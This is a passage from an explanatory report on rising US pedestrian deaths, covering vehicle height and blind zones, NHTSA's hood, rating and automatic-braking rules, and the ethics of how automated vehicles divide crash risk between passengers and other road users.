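Tyndall's ranges depend on whether drivers would speed up after switching from a light truck to a car. Light trucks in the sample were travelling at an average of 21.1 mph when they hit someone, and cars at 23.5 mph. The lower figures assume that people drive more slowly because their vehicle is large, so they would speed up in a car and cancel part of the benefit. The higher figures assume that their speed would not change.

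The largest estimates are based on a hypothetical country with no SUVs, pickups or vans. Americans already owned tens of millions of them in 2009, so those estimates do little to explain why deaths rose afterwards. The Times calculation using the hoods of 2002 is more relevant to that rise. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *The deadly rise of giant trucks and SUVs* reports that the newspaper concluded 200 to 400 fewer pedestrians a year would have died if vehicles had stayed about the same size for the past 25 years. That is about 10% of the recent increase in deaths. Annual pedestrian deaths rose by about 2,800 between 2010 and 2024, so roughly 2,500 of those additional deaths need another explanation.

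Even 10% may be too high, because some of the increase in hood height since 2002 came before 2009, while deaths were still falling. On the other hand, federal records leave out crashes in driveways, in parking lots and on private roads, where a driver pulling away may not see a small child in front of the hood.

The median front-end height in Tyndall's data exaggerates how much taller the vehicles that hit pedestrians became. It rose by 6 cm between 2016 and 2021. Cars cluster around 106 cm and light trucks around 131 cm, so the median lies in the gap between them and moves quickly as light trucks become more common. The proportion of light trucks rose by only 4.3 percentage points, enough to raise the average height by about 1 cm. At Tyndall's rate, a 6 cm rise would make a collision about 13% more likely to kill, so using the median makes taller vehicles seem to explain a larger share of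 the increase in total pedestrian deaths, which was about a fifth in those years.

### Thicker pillars

All of these estimates except Tyndall's 2021 study concern what happens after a vehicle hits someone. Large vehicles may also hit more people, because their drivers can't see as much of the road. One reason is their thick A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windshield that hold up the roof. A-pillars are the clearest case in modern vehicle design of risk being shifted from occupants to other road users.

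The A-pillars that support a vehicle's roof can also hide a person in a crosswalk from the driver. GAO interviewed Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mazda and Subaru, and all five said that A-pillars can create blind zones. Four said the pillars had grown along with their vehicles, because larger vehicles need larger pillars to meet the federal standards that protect occupants. One explained that a heavier vehicle needs thicker pillars to be safe in a rollover. The federal roof-strength standard requires the roof to withstand a force of three times the vehicle's weight, or one and a half times for heavier models, so within each class a heavier vehicle needs a stronger roof.

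A few centimetres of pillar can make a surprisingly large difference. Drivers look with two eyes, so the pillar completely hides only what neither eye can see. With w for the width of the pillar, e for the distance between the eyes, d for the distance from the eyes to the pillar and D for the distance to the pedestrian, the width of the hidden strip is:

w + (w − e) × (D − d) / d

If a driver's eyes are 6.5 cm apart and 70 cm from the pillar, a 9 cm wide pillar hides a strip 42 cm across 10 metres away, barely enough to cover a person. A 12 cm pillar hides a strip 85 cm across. The driver can see part of the strip by leaning forward, but has to think of doing so. During a turn, the hidden strip sweeps across the street, and someone walking at the right pace can stay inside it for several steps.

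Carmakers can avoid at least part of this transfer. One company told GAO that it uses high-strength materials to keep its pillars relatively narrow even though its vehicles have grown. Another puts a small window between the pillar and the side mirror on every model it sells in the United States.

Hoods and mirrors enlarge the blind zone too. In 2025, researchers from IIHS and the Transportation Department's Volpe Center reported on six top-selling models built between 1997 and 2023. An average-sized man could see less of the area ahead in later versions of all six, and the SUVs had the largest decline. The Times used a three-dimensional scanner to compare current pickups with versions from the 1990s or early 2000s. Kelley Blue Book, which publishes car prices and reviews, reports that the blind zone had nearly doubled in the Chevrolet Silverado, grown by about 60% in the GMC Sierra and Toyota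 Tacoma, and grown by about 25% in the Ford F-150.

### Counting crashes in turns

No federal database records the size of each vehicle's blind zones, so GAO looked for indirect evidence of their effect in fatal pedestrian crashes at intersections from 2016 to 2023. It assumed that a blind zone is more likely to contribute to a crash when the vehicle is turning than when it is going straight. If large vehicles have worse blind zones, turns should make up a larger share of their fatal crashes than of smaller vehicles' fatal crashes.

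In GAO's data, 373 of the cars that killed pedestrians were turning and 2,595 were going straight, so the odds of turning were 0.14. For pickups, the numbers were 575 and 774, so the odds were 0.74, about 5.2 times the odds for cars. GAO found similar results after adjusting for light, weather, urban or rural location, and the pedestrian's age and sex.

| Vehicle | Odds of turning, relative to cars |
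| --- | --- |
| SUVs and vans | 2.4 |
| Pickups | 5.1 |
| Medium-duty trucks | 8.7 |
| Heavy-duty trucks | 16.5 |

Heavy-duty trucks were especially dangerous in right turns, with odds about 40 times those of cars. Fatal crashes in turns were also more likely to involve women, children and people over 50. Shorter people are harder to see over a hood, but GAO notes that older people may also be slower to get out of the way.

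GAO's data contain only fatal crashes, so a ratio of 5.1 does not mean that a turning pickup is five times as likely as a turning car to kill someone. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many turns each kind of vehicle made safely. The same ratio could arise if pickups killed unusually few people while going straight.

Tall hoods could also produce the pattern even if every driver had a perfect view. Vehicles turn slowly, and a pedestrian hit by a car at low speed usually survives. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* shows that pickups cause serious injuries at lower speeds than cars do. A pickup that hits someone while turning is therefore more likely than a car to appear in the fatal-crash records. GAO's figures are consistent with blind zones causing deaths, but they can't be used to separate the effect of blind zones from that of the vehicle's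 front.

The data suggest a rough upper limit on the pedestrian deaths that blind zones cause when drivers turn at intersections. SUVs, vans and pickups killed pedestrians in 1,118 of the turning crashes that GAO analysed, or about 140 a year. Even if blind zones had caused all of those crashes, they would account for only a small part of the rise in pedestrian deaths. The limit doesn't cover crashes away from intersections, drivers who pull forward over someone from a standstill, or nonfatal injuries, which are far more common. Tyndall's 2021 study offers some further evidence. It compared the number of pedestrian deaths across metropolitan areas, so the result should include deaths from any extra collisions that large vehicles cause. Yet its estimate for 2019 was less than half what the later method gives for the whole country that year. Leaving out rural areas, where 14% of Americans live,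 accounts for only part of the gap.

### Why the Transportation Department rejected further analysis

GAO made two recommendations to the Transportation Department, which includes NHTSA. The first was to settle on a method of measuring how well drivers can see pedestrians and cyclists from passenger vehicles and commercial trucks. The department agreed and began research in 2025, which it expects to finish in 2027, but the research covers only light vehicles.

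The second recommendation was to "fully analyze and address" the risks that poor visibility poses to people outside the vehicle. The department refused, saying that the recommendation rested on three flawed assumptions:

- that data already exist to isolate the effect of visibility from everything else;
- that a more limited view creates a measurable and unreasonable risk in actual traffic;
- that a change of policy could reduce whatever effect the analysis found.

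GAO denied making the first two assumptions. It wrote that the analysis could include finding gaps in the data, and that the department would be investigating whether limited visibility is dangerous. On the third point, it answered that the department was well placed to work out which policy changes would reduce the risks.

The department's first objection is partly right, since GAO's study could not isolate the effect of visibility. But that is a reason to collect more data, and once the department can measure blind zones, it can match the measurements to its crash records. The second objection uses the 1966 Safety Act's phrase "unreasonable risk", but NHTSA would have to show such a risk only before issuing a standard, not before studying the question. GAO did invite this objection by asking the department to analyse and address the risks in a single recommendation, which sounds like a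 commitment to act whatever the analysis finds.

London's permit scheme for trucks is the kind of policy whose benefit the department doubted in its third objection. Transport for London officials told GAO that it was not yet clear whether the scheme had reduced pedestrian and cyclist deaths, and that they would examine its results in 2028.

### What else could explain the rise

Pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose by about 65% between 2010 and 2024. The Times attributes 200 to 400 deaths a year to larger vehicles, about 3 to 6% of the total. If, in line with that estimate, taller hoods made each collision 5% more likely to kill, other changes must have raised deaths by about 57% (1.57 × 1.05 ≈ 1.65).

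Smartphones can't fully explain the rise in pedestrian deaths. They distract both drivers and pedestrians, and they spread during these years, but they also spread in other wealthy countries, most of which had no similar rise. Phones could still do more harm in America, where people drive more and often at higher speeds.

Canada provides a similar test of the effect of vehicle size, because Canadians buy much the same vehicles and have also turned to large pickups and SUVs. *The Deadly Rise of Giant Trucks*, on the technology blog Pixel Envy, criticises the Times for not asking why Canada had no comparable surge in pedestrian deaths. It cites an IIHS comparison of overall traffic deaths, which pointed to Canada's lower speed limits, better compliance with them, stricter drunk-driving enforcement and greater use of public transport. The average distance driven was also growing in the United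 States but not in Canada.

The Canadian record rules out vehicle size as the main cause of the American surge, but it is consistent with the smaller effect that the Times found. Roughly 300 pedestrians die in Canada each year. An effect of 3 to 6% would add 9 to 18 deaths, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 17, so nobody could detect the effect in the annual totals.

Speed affects a pedestrian's risk of death in a collision much more than vehicle height does. In Tyndall's model, going from 30 to 40 mph more than doubles that risk. At those speeds, 10 cm of extra height adds about as much risk as driving 3 mph faster. A small general increase in speeds on streets where people walk could therefore matter as much as the increase in vehicle height. Tyndall's data can't show whether speeds increased, because police recorded a speed in fewer than a third of the crashes.

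Darkness and road design help explain when and where pedestrians die. More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened after dark, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). In Tyndall's sample, 15.6% of pedestrians hit at night died, compared with 2.8% of those hit in daylight, and much of the difference remained after allowing for speed. GHSA found that between 2017 and 2023, annual pedestrian deaths rose by 1,164 in places without a sidewalk and by 167 in places with one. Nearly 1,200 pedestrians died on freeways in 2023, some of them stranded motorists who had left their cars.

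Darkness and missing sidewalks were not new in 2009, so they could have produced the rise in pedestrian deaths only if something else changed, such as more people walking along fast suburban roads or drivers paying less attention after dark. Carrier Management (2025) reports that 29% of pedestrians aged 16 and over who died in 2023 had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%, but a figure for one year can't explain the rise either.

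Homelessness could put more people at risk, since those who live beside busy roads often cross them on foot and at night. National crash records don't include whether a victim had a home, so the effect of homelessness is hard to measure. But the federal government's annual count of homeless people fell between 2010 and 2016, while pedestrian deaths were climbing, and rose sharply in 2024, when pedestrian deaths fell. Homelessness may explain part of the increase in some cities, but it is unlikely to explain most of the national increase.

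The decline since 2022 is also hard to attribute to vehicle size, because pedestrian deaths fell by 13% in three years while tall vehicles remained popular. Automatic braking may have contributed as it became more common in new vehicles, and driving habits may have improved after the pandemic. But between 2023 and 2024, pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose by 3% in collisions with SUVs, even though they fell by 5% overall.

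## American pedestrian standards proposed and postponed, 2015 to 2026

By 2015, American pedestrian deaths had been rising for about six years, and neither federal standards nor federal ratings covered the harm the front of a car does to a pedestrian. NHTSA had abandoned its 1981 proposal for softer bumpers and rescinded its rule on wheel projections. Since 2015, it has pursued a binding standard for hoods, pedestrian tests in its consumer ratings, and a requirement that new vehicles brake automatically for pedestrians. By December 2026, only the pedestrian tests in the ratings had taken effect.

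### The hood standard

In September 2024, NHTSA proposed Standard No. 228, which would apply to cars, SUVs, pickups and vans rated at up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) fully loaded. That includes the large pickups and SUVs that are more common in the United States than elsewhere. The test comes from Global Technical Regulation No. 9, which NHTSA helped write. Engineers would fire two headforms at the hood, one representing the head of a six-year-old and the other that of an average man. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) could not exceed 1,000 on about two-thirds of the hood and 1,700 on the rest, and the manufacturer would choose which parts had the higher limit.

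The test simulates crashes at up to 40 km/h, a range that covers about 70% of pedestrian injuries. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save 67 lives a year, slightly under 1% of the 7,080 pedestrians killed in 2024. Even in 40 km/h crashes, the head hits the top of the hood in only about 15% of pedestrian deaths, and a softer hood helps less at higher speeds. Most vehicles built on international designs already have suitable hoods, as the trade publication CBT News reported, so the standard would mainly change pickups and other vehicles designed for the American market.

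Saving 67 lives a year would still justify considerable expense. In 2024, the Transportation Department valued preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the annual benefit would be about $870 million, or about $55 per vehicle when spread over 16 million new vehicles. If only a quarter of them needed new hoods, makers could spend up to about $220 on each of those before the cost exceeded the benefit.

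The proposal covers large pickups but only partly addresses the danger of their tall fronts. As in the European tests, engineers measure the test area along a tape that starts at the ground. On a pickup with an upright front and a hood edge 120 cm high, the first 120 cm of tape lies below the hood. A six-year-old is about that tall, so the child's head would hit the grille. NHTSA raised the possibility of testing the grilles of large vehicles but left it out of the proposed text. A pickup could therefore comply without changing the part most likely to hit a young child's head.

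Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, strongly urged NHTSA to adopt the standard. Carmakers have a reasonable argument for more time, since the proposal would cover every new vehicle from the first September at least two years after a final rule. A pickup may go much longer than that between redesigns, and adding clearance above the engine can require new fenders and hinges as well as a new hood. The EU gave existing heavy models about ten years to meet its 2009 regulation. Applying the standard to newly designed models first would give carmakers more time without weakening the test.

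NHTSA extended the comment period but had not issued a final rule by December 2026. It is unclear whether the agency still intends to. The law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, a summary of the plans released in July 2026, does not mention the hood standard. It describes a department concentrating on automated vehicles and fuel economy and leaving most other rules for later. An executive order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. Even if NHTSA had issued the standard in December 2026, compliance would not have begun until September 2029.

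### Pedestrian tests in the ratings

In December 2015, NHTSA proposed adding pedestrian tests to the New Car Assessment Program, starting with 2019 models, and counting the results toward a vehicle's overall star rating. It did not carry out the plan. The infrastructure law of November 2021 then required the agency to add information about protecting vulnerable road users. NHTSA had to choose technologies, develop tests, rate each technology and include those ratings in the vehicle's overall rating.

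In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) adopted most of Euro NCAP's tests of vehicle fronts.

| Test | Impact speed | Result for full points | Result for no points | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 40 km/h | HIC of 650 | HIC of 1,700 | 18 |
| Upper leg | 20–33 km/h | 5,000 newtons of force and 285 newton-metres of bending | 6,000 newtons or 350 newton-metres | 9 |
| Lower leg | 40 km/h | 282 newton-metres of shin bending and 19 mm of knee ligament stretch | 340 newton-metres or 22 mm | 9 |

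A vehicle passes with 21.6 of the 36 points, or 60%. One with perfect leg scores could pass with only a fifth of the head points, although head injuries cause most pedestrian deaths. The upper-leg test strikes at a fixed distance of 775 mm from the ground, measured along the vehicle's front. That point is near the hood edge on an ordinary car but well below it on a tall pickup, so the test does not measure what a chest-high edge would do to a pedestrian.

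NHTSA had traditionally based its crash ratings on its own tests, but for the pedestrian tests carmakers submit their own results, as they already did for crash-avoidance features. They can use computer simulations if they also supply physical tests that support the model. Simulation saves a lot of work because the head test uses a grid with points every 100 mm, so an area 1.4 metres wide and 1.1 metres deep would have about 180 points.

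NHTSA checks selected models by testing ten head points and all the required leg points. It replaces the maker's leg results with its own and uses the ten head results to correct the rest of the head data. The correction works best if the maker's figures are too favourable by a similar amount everywhere, because ten tests can miss isolated errors. If ten of 180 points were much more dangerous than reported, ten points chosen at random would miss all of them more than half the time.

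American carmakers report their own results for the pedestrian rating, just as they certify their own compliance with binding standards. But a vehicle that violates a binding standard is subject to recall, while one that fails the pedestrian rating can stay on sale unchanged.

### Why the ratings started a year late

NHTSA planned to begin with 2026 models. In April 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and suppliers, asked for a delay of at least a year. NHTSA granted a one-year delay that September in its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025).

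The alliance's best argument was that NHTSA had not published its test procedures, so a company that paid for tests might have had to repeat them under different instructions. NHTSA accepted this argument and published the procedures after announcing the delay. Companies that sold cars in Europe already had experience with similar tests, but the American version differed in details such as how to define the corner of a bumper and how to check that an active hood detects a pedestrian. Makers of pickups sold only in North America had less experience with such tests.

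The alliance also said that companies needed time to redesign vehicles, buy equipment and upgrade laboratories. The need for equipment justified a short delay, but the need for redesigns was a weaker reason because no vehicle has to pass. NHTSA replied that a consumer program need not wait until most vehicles can do well. Buyers can use a poor result even if the maker will not redesign the vehicle for several years.

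Critics also complained that a pass-or-fail result would not help buyers compare vehicles or reward small improvements. A model whose score rose from 10 points to 20 would still fail. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would have benefits, but pointed out that checkmarks had worked for other features. The share of vehicles meeting its criteria for forward collision warning rose from about 6% in 2011 to 92% in 2023, though the ratings don't account for the whole increase because carmakers had also promised in 2016 to install such warnings. In its hood proposal, however, NHTSA had noted that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear cameras while it relied on ratings to promote them.

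### The first results

On September 18, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced that 102 models from 10 manufacturers had passed the pedestrian safety test. A yellow box on each vehicle's page shows whether it passed or failed, or whether results are pending or not submitted. The announcement does not give the number of failures, and a company that expects a poor result can decline to submit one, so the 102 passes do not show what proportion of new models protect pedestrians well.

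The pedestrian result does not change a vehicle's stars, which still come from frontal, side and rollover tests. An SUV can fail the pedestrian tests and still earn five stars, much as European cars could before Euro NCAP combined its scores in 2009. NHTSA calls the pass-or-fail system temporary, and the 2021 law requires the agency to include pedestrian protection in the overall rating. But the agency has proposed delaying its planned crash-avoidance rating by one year and its updated crashworthiness ratings by two, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*.

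NHTSA has also asked for comments on whether its list of recommended features should include automatic reverse braking that can avoid pedestrians. Such systems could help protect children behind vehicles in driveways.

### From a voluntary promise to a braking rule

In March 2016, 20 carmakers, representing more than 99% of the American market, promised to install automatic emergency braking on at least 95% of their new vehicles. NHTSA and IIHS brokered the commitment, which did not require the systems to detect pedestrians. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could qualify by slowing the vehicle by only 10 mph in a test at 25 mph, so it could still hit the target at 15 mph.

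The companies completed the last stage in 2026, when Stellantis finished adding the systems to its heaviest pickups and vans. By then, most systems could do much more than the companies had promised. IIHS had begun rating pedestrian braking in 2019 and later added night tests. In its 2024 hood proposal, NHTSA cited data showing that about 87% of vehicles produced had pedestrian braking.

The 2021 infrastructure law also ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking. The agency proposed Standard No. 127 in June 2023 and issued it in May 2024 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The systems must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and 45 mph for pedestrians (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). In NHTSA's tests, they must avoid hitting another vehicle at up to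 62 mph and pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year, including those of vehicle occupants. It estimated an average cost of only about $23 per vehicle because most new vehicles already had much of the necessary equipment.

### False braking, the lawsuit and the new deadline

Carmakers argued that available technology could not reliably meet the no-contact requirement and that vehicles would brake when neither their drivers nor the drivers behind expected it. Some trade-off is inevitable, because braking later causes fewer false alarms but more collisions. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 0.9 g takes about 1.9 seconds and 16 metres to stop, and in that time a person walking at 5 km/h covers 2.6 metres. To avoid contact, the car may have to brake while the person is still on the curb and might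 not cross.

NHTSA largely denied the industry's petition to reconsider the rule in November 2024, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025. The federal appeals court in Washington put the case on hold. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the department told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to give carmakers two more years.

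NHTSA published that proposal on November 24, 2026. It would move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency finalises the change.

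Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that about 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It also says the decision is hard to reconcile with the department's efforts to deploy automated vehicles faster, since they also rely on automatic braking.

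NHTSA's results suggest that many of the cars counted in the 90% figure could not pass the new tests. But tests of 2025 models are weak evidence of what companies could achieve by September 2029. If companies struggle mainly with high speeds and low light, NHTSA could delay those requirements and keep the 2029 deadline for the rest. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save 360 lives a year, so a two-year delay could lead to up to about 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of the vehicles built during the delay. The number would be smaller if companies improved their systems anyway.

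### How well pedestrian braking works

Pedestrian braking already prevents some collisions. In 2022, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS analysed nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes and compared vehicles with and without it. Vehicles that had it showed a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes and a 30% lower rate of crashes that injured a pedestrian. The reduction was about a third both in daylight and on lit streets after dark. She found no benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the vehicle was turning.

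A 2025 study by a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA used many more records and found a smaller effect, a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Systems designed to recognise pedestrians may miss cyclists, which could account for part of the difference. The benefit of the systems studied is therefore uncertain, and newer ones may perform better.

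Neither percentage applies directly to deaths. More than three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen after dark, and many happen on fast roads, where Cicchino found the systems least effective. The requirement to detect people in darkness is therefore one of the most valuable parts of Standard No. 127, and one of the hardest to meet. The systems also had no measured benefit when vehicles were turning, and turns make up a much larger share of fatal pedestrian crashes for pickups than for cars.

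### Can sensors replace a safer front?

Automatic braking can prevent a collision, which a softer hood cannot. When the system detects a pedestrian too late to stop, braking can still slow the car to a speed that the hood standard covers. For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 0.9 g over the last 9 metres hits the person at about 39 km/h. NHTSA accounted for Standard No. 127 when it estimated the benefits of the hood standard, so the 67 lives saved are in addition to those that automatic braking would save.

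If automatic braking prevents 27% of collisions and a safer front reduces the risk of death in the rest by 10%, then out of every 100 pedestrians who would otherwise have died, braking saves 27 and the front saves about 7 more. Without automatic braking, the front would have saved 10. Better sensors therefore reduce the value of a safer front, but they would have to prevent nearly every collision to eliminate it. A softer hood also works in the dark and when the car is turning, and does not depend on software recognising a person.

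The department is nevertheless considering whether sensors could replace one structural requirement. Its July 2026 agenda, as Sidley describes it, includes a plan to seek comments on exempting passenger vehicles with automatic-braking and other crash-avoidance sensors from the bumper standard, which aims to limit repair costs. An exemption might let designers use softer bumpers that do less damage to a pedestrian's legs. But the standard also keeps cars' bumpers at similar heights, and carmakers used the same height range in their 2003 agreement to make light trucks less dangerous to cars. An exemption without a replacement height rule could weaken that protection for people in other vehicles.

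## How an automated vehicle divides risk between its passengers and others

Automatic emergency braking takes over for a second or two when a collision is close, but an automated driving system does all the driving, at least under set conditions. Its software chooses the speed, following distance and lane position throughout the trip, and each choice affects who is likely to get hurt. For example, a car that leaves more room for a cyclist on its right brings its passengers closer to oncoming traffic.

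Human drivers make the same choices, but mostly by instinct and in different ways. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) points out that automated vehicles must encode these trade-offs systematically, across every vehicle. A manufacturer can therefore decide in advance how to divide the risk, and a setting that slightly favours passengers will affect every road user the fleet encounters. The manufacturer can also change the setting with a software update, which is much easier than redesigning a hood.

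### The Mercedes-Benz remark

At the 2016 Paris Motor Show, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that the company's automated cars would protect their passengers first if they could not protect everyone. "Save the one in the car," he said, if that is the only death you know you can prevent. He reasoned that crashes are chaotic, so a car might sacrifice its passenger and still not save the people outside (Morris, 2016, *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*).

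Daimler, the parent company, soon replied that the magazine had misquoted him. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces the company's statement that no programmer or automated system has the right to decide whose life is worth more. Daimler also said that German law did not allow it to favour one person over another and that it had never made "a decision in favor of vehicle occupants".

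Von Hugo overlooks how much better protected a passenger is than a pedestrian. A belted passenger in a modern car will often survive hitting a barrier at a speed that would kill a pedestrian. When both outcomes are uncertain, the crash that the car's structure can absorb may be the most likely to leave everybody alive.

Daimler's reply doesn't settle the matter either. In the same interview, von Hugo said that 99% of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of situations where they would have to choose whom to save. That work also divides risk between passengers and others. A company that refuses to rank lives still has to choose how fast its cars drive past a row of parked vehicles, and a higher speed saves the passengers time but increases the danger to anyone who steps out.

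### Approving of one car and buying another

Four months before the Mercedes remark, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported six online surveys on the same question. The participants were Americans recruited between June and November 2015 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

| Participants | What the survey asked | Result |
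| --- | --- | --- |
| 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 451 | Should a car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian, or a larger number? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely would you be to buy each kind of car, imagining a family member in it with you? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
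| 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
| 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely would you be to consider buying an automated car with and without such a law? | Median of 59 without the law, 21 with it |

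Most respondents thought a car should minimise deaths and were happy for other people to own such a car, but preferred their own car to protect them. Buyers of heavy vehicles face a similar conflict.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a law requiring every car to minimise deaths might put people off automated cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose that automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and that a law about unavoidable crashes would prevent five more a year. If the law delayed adoption of the cars by a year, it would take 200 years to make up for the 1,000 lives lost. The argument is much weaker against rules for everyday driving. A minimum distance for passing cyclists would apply on millions of trips, and few buyers would reject a car because of it.

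The surveys are better evidence of a conflict between moral views and self-interest than of what people will buy. The respondents did not represent the whole population, the cars were not yet for sale, and the outcome in every scenario was certain. The researchers cautioned that opinions might change. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) adds that results could differ outside the United States.

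John Adams, the geographer who argued that Britain's seat-belt law had failed, objects in *Driverless Cars and the Trolley Problem* that the surveys asked people to answer as drivers or passengers, never as pedestrians or cyclists. This is mostly fair, although one survey did ask how comfortable people were with other people's cars following each rule. Asking half the respondents to imagine they were crossing the street would show how much their moral views depend on the position they imagine themselves in.

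### German and European recommendations

Germany's transport minister set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Its 14 members included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and the president of a motoring club, but nobody from an organisation for pedestrians or cyclists. Even so, the commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) calls for cars that drive defensively, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". It also calls for automated vehicles to be approved only if they cause less harm overall than human drivers.

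For unavoidable crashes, the commission prohibited any distinction by age, sex or health, and refused to offset one person's life against the lives of several others. It held that passengers have no duty to sacrifice themselves, but also that people who help to create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". This rule would presumably forbid a car from swerving onto a sidewalk to save its passengers. It is harder to apply to a cyclist, who takes part in traffic but adds little to its dangers.

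The commission did think that makers might be justified in programming cars to minimise the number of people hurt, provided this reduced every road user's risk equally. Such a rule would be in everyone's interest before anyone knew who the victims would be, and the commission compared it to compulsory vaccination. The comparison works only if everyone benefits. Someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car gains nothing from a setting that protects passengers by putting cyclists at greater risk.

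Three years later, an expert group chaired by Bonnefon and advising the European Commission recommended a more specific measure in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). It compares each group's share of the harm on the roads with its share of the time people spend there. If cyclists accounted for 2% of the hours and 10% of the deaths, for instance, their share of the deaths would be five times their share of the hours. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce that ratio, perhaps by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space.

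Cyclists travel more slowly than cars, so their disadvantage would look even larger per kilometre than per hour. Under either measure, the proposal makes cars adapt to vulnerable road users, whereas American cities in the 1920s made pedestrians adapt.

The European group attached several conditions, including that a car must be able to detect the people it is supposed to protect and that helping them must not raise the total harm to any other group above its current level. If automated driving makes passengers much safer overall, a maker can meet the second condition and still give up a little of that gain to protect cyclists, because passengers would remain safer than they are with human drivers.

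The group proposed accepting what a car does in an unavoidable crash if the car had managed risk properly beforehand and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. It did not try to specify the right action in every dilemma. If a car crashed while driving fast near a playground, an investigator would therefore ask why it was going that fast, as well as whom it hit.

### From dilemmas to everyday risk

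Most early discussion of automated vehicles used versions of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, the transportation engineer Noah Goodall (2016) thought these puzzles were a poor guide to driving, because they offer only two options, each with a certain outcome. He accepted that they can expose flaws in a rule. For example, a car that always minimised harm would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without.

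In one of Goodall's examples, a car estimates a 90% chance that a pedestrian is on the sidewalk ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road if she is there, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 63% chance that she will be in the road ahead (0.9 × 0.7). If it changes lanes, there is a 2% chance that another vehicle is in the way. To choose, the software also needs an estimate of how bad each collision would be.

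A Google patent from 2015 shows how such a calculation might work. A car is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic signal, and it could move left for a better view. The software assigns each possible mishap a magnitude and multiplies that by the mishap's probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so it adds 1 point to the total risk of moving. Being hit from behind by another vehicle has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so it adds 3. Goodall notes that the figures are only illustrations and that Google may never have used such a system.

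Patrick Lin made a similar argument about routine driving, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). He regarded braking, following distance and the way a car passes cyclists as moral choices about risk to different road users. A single such choice is unlikely to hurt anyone, but over millions of trips, any imbalance in the software will affect how many people are injured.

Goodall also saw that reducing the total risk can be unfair. Another patent describes a car that is travelling between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less harm overall. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though nobody had consented to the change. A car that kept further back from heavy vehicles than from light ones could have a similar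 effect. If poorer people tend to own the lighter, cheaper cars, they would bear more of the risk.

Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes an experiment in which members of the public chose where an automated car should drive in its lane. Staying in the middle gave the lowest total chance of an accident. Respondents kept the car there when the vehicles on either side held equal numbers of people, but moved it closer to the vehicle with fewer occupants when the numbers differed. A rule that only counts people in this way could endanger cyclists, who usually ride alone and have no bodywork to protect them.

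### Passing a cyclist with a van oncoming

The same car can drive differently under different rules for dividing risk. In this invented example, an automated car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a van approaches from the other direction. The car can pass close to the cyclist, or pass wide and come closer to the van. The table gives each person's chance of being killed, in ten-millionths.

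| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near pass | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Wide pass | 5 | 4 | 9 |

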